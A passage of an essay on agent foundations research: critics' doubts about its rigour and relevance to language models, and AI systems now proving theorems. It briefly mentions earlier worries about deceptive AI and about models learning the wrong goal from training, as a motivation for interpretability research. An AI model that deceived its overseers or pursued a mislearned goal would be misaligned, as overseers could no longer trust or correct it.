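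Mateusz Bagiński, who found the essay partly convincing, suggested that agency might belong with the study of complex systems, where theorists often set out to explain surprising measurements. His example was Kleiber's law, under which an animal's energy use grows roughly as the three-quarter power of its weight. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another therefore uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists had measured this long before Geoffrey West and his colleagues derived it from the way bodies distribute resources.

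When pressed, Altair defended a more modest position. He said that by "experiments" he didn't mean all contact with reality, that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, and that he will look for ways to test his theory once he has one. After more than three years of work, he didn't yet have a theory. His position is reasonable at an early stage, and it is close to what the critic wanted, except that the tests come later.

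### From ideal agents to trained networks

Turing's theorems apply to every computer program, including language models, but a theorem about agents applies to a language model only if the model is close enough to the kind of agent in the theorem. Engineers train neural networks and then see how they behave, rather than designing them to meet a definition of agency. The anonymous critic quoted Nate Soares, who had led MIRI, predicting that the first artificial minds would be a "spaghetti-code mess" with no separate part that contains the goal.

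The critic's main worry about rigour was that proofs, even correct ones, make the whole argument look reliable, including the untested step from a toy model to a real system. On some days, the critic was half-tempted to believe that most alignment theory gives a "veneer of respectability" to guesses about toy models. Cryptographers had a similar dispute over the phrase "provably secure".

*Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* (IanWS, 2026) compares the field with the work of Jacques Lacan, a French psychoanalyst who wrote about desire in algebraic symbols. One reader listed several researchers who don't write in the wordy, metaphorical style that the essay criticises. Another noticed that the essay accuses agent foundations of both lacking rigour and being too interested in it. Someone who had given a university talk on the field in Tokyo had a more specific complaint.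 If these theories apply to any agent, the speaker argued, people should be able to investigate whether ChatGPT uses functional decision theory, or whether its beliefs behave like a logical inductor's. Language models had been available for years, but the speaker knew of hardly any attempts to do this beyond asking the models questions.

Defenders replied that we may learn little about superintelligence from current models, because an AI system could invent a completely different kind of AI. On this view, studying today's systems is like searching under a street lamp because the light is better there. But if superintelligence could be that different, it is also harder to explain why theorems about ideal agents would describe it any better. Others in the discussion expected future systems to resemble today's to some extent, since companies are building on today's systems to develop them.

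There is at least one small success. Wyeth predicted that language models would be fairly good, without extra training, at predicting sequences generated according to Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, and later results appeared to confirm this. He admits that the connection is very loose. In July 2026 AIXI Labs announced that it would study the risks of superintelligence using AIXI, the ideal agent based on Solomonoff's theory, and use the results to build prototype safety measures. If the prototypes work on real language models, they will be much better evidence than Wyeth's prediction.

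David Manheim argued in 2023 that mathematical alignment research had already influenced machine learning. Researchers study the insides of neural networks partly because earlier theorists worried about deceptive AI. Theorists thinking about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, had also foreseen that a system might learn the wrong goal from its training. One reader objected that this early work contained careful thinking but hardly any mathematics. Manheim replied that the reader was defining mathematical work too narrowly, since five to seven years earlier people had called almost everything in agent foundations "mathematical AI research". He may be right about the label, but his examples show the value of good concepts and give very little evidence about the value of theorems.

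### Whether respect spreads

Computing is only a partial precedent for this. Theory helped computer science look like a science to its funders, but mathematicians have honoured the mathematical part of the field, not engineering work such as compilers.

Theorists have begun to take alignment theory more seriously. Aaronson started teaching a course on "AI Alignment Theory" at the University of Texas at Austin in 2026. *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a third conference on agent foundations, for about 35 people, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. These examples don't show that mathematicians now think better of other alignment research, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour.

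Many mathematicians became concerned about AI in 2026 for a different reason: it had started doing their job. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists about how AI companies were treating mathematics. Aaronson wants mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists to press the companies on much more, including the pace of AI progress and alignment. If they do, it will be more because of the companies' proofs than because of any theorem about agents.

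Mathematicians' approval of the theorems could also do harm if it made people more confident in AI systems that the theorems don't describe. It would then be the veneer that Altair's critic complained about. The critic asked why anyone in AI safety should give money or status to a "cute branch of essentially-math". Altair replied that his goal was "unequivocally, 100%" to reduce the risk from AI, and that he intended to apply the theory eventually.

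### Time, and AI systems that prove theorems

Cook's paper came 35 years after Turing's, and a wait of 50 years would have done no great harm. Altair wrote in 2025 that he wouldn't be surprised to need a few more years before he had a theory to test. Resolution was founded on the view that companies may develop superintelligence within the next few years. Yudkowsky, who started MIRI's programme, has concluded that the programme will not be ready in time.

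Manheim thought that was premature. Nobody knows how much time there is, and governments might slow AI development. Even if simpler methods work on the first human-level systems, somebody will still have to align much more capable ones later. Mathematical research is also cheap, and many people who are good at it would not be as good at machine learning. These are sensible reasons to fund some of this research, but they don't make it likely to finish in time.

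AI systems might speed up the formalisation of agency, since proofs have become much cheaper. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each. In November 2026, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP.

Some mathematicians have concluded that the valuable part of their work lies elsewhere. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes that human authors should get credit for choosing problems, creating concepts and organising theories, but not for anything standard AI tools can reproduce. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls that one of his two best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the preliminaries right. Their point about mathematics in general applies especially well to agent foundations, where Altair is stuck on what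 he calls "pre-theorem work".

Agent foundations researchers have found AI less useful for that part. One of them, answering the March 2026 question *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, said that models were good at finding known facts and sometimes at combining them into a dense proof. For anything new, they were "almost always useless", because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. When someone asked about two newer models, the answer was that it was too early to tell. Companies have released stronger models since. In October, *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), which Ngo mentored, acknowledged "substantial AI assistance" with its mathematics.

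Resolution is betting much more heavily on automation. Its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that AI systems can now make real progress on theory, and that theoretical results can be checked in more ways than the results of experiments that just try to raise a score. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, once doubted that MIRI's theorems would matter.

In one of Resolution's first projects, AI agents translated the proof of resolution of singularities into Lean (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 478*). This famous theorem in geometry makes it possible to replace a shape that has sharp points or crossings with a smooth one. A researcher and the agents first wrote a 112-page plan. The agents then produced roughly 600,000 lines in about a week, using an estimated $135,000 of computing. Resolution has already used the result to extend singular learning theory, which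 uses this geometry to study how neural networks learn.

In that case, mathematicians had settled the definitions and the proof decades earlier. In agent foundations, an AI system that can prove anything provable would still need somebody to tell it what an agent is. It could make a wrong definition easier to discover, because researchers could quickly see what followed from it and whether the consequences made sense. But automated proof also weakens MIRI's 2013 plan to interest mathematicians in precisely stated problems, because an AI system may now solve such a problem before any mathematician takes an interest in it.
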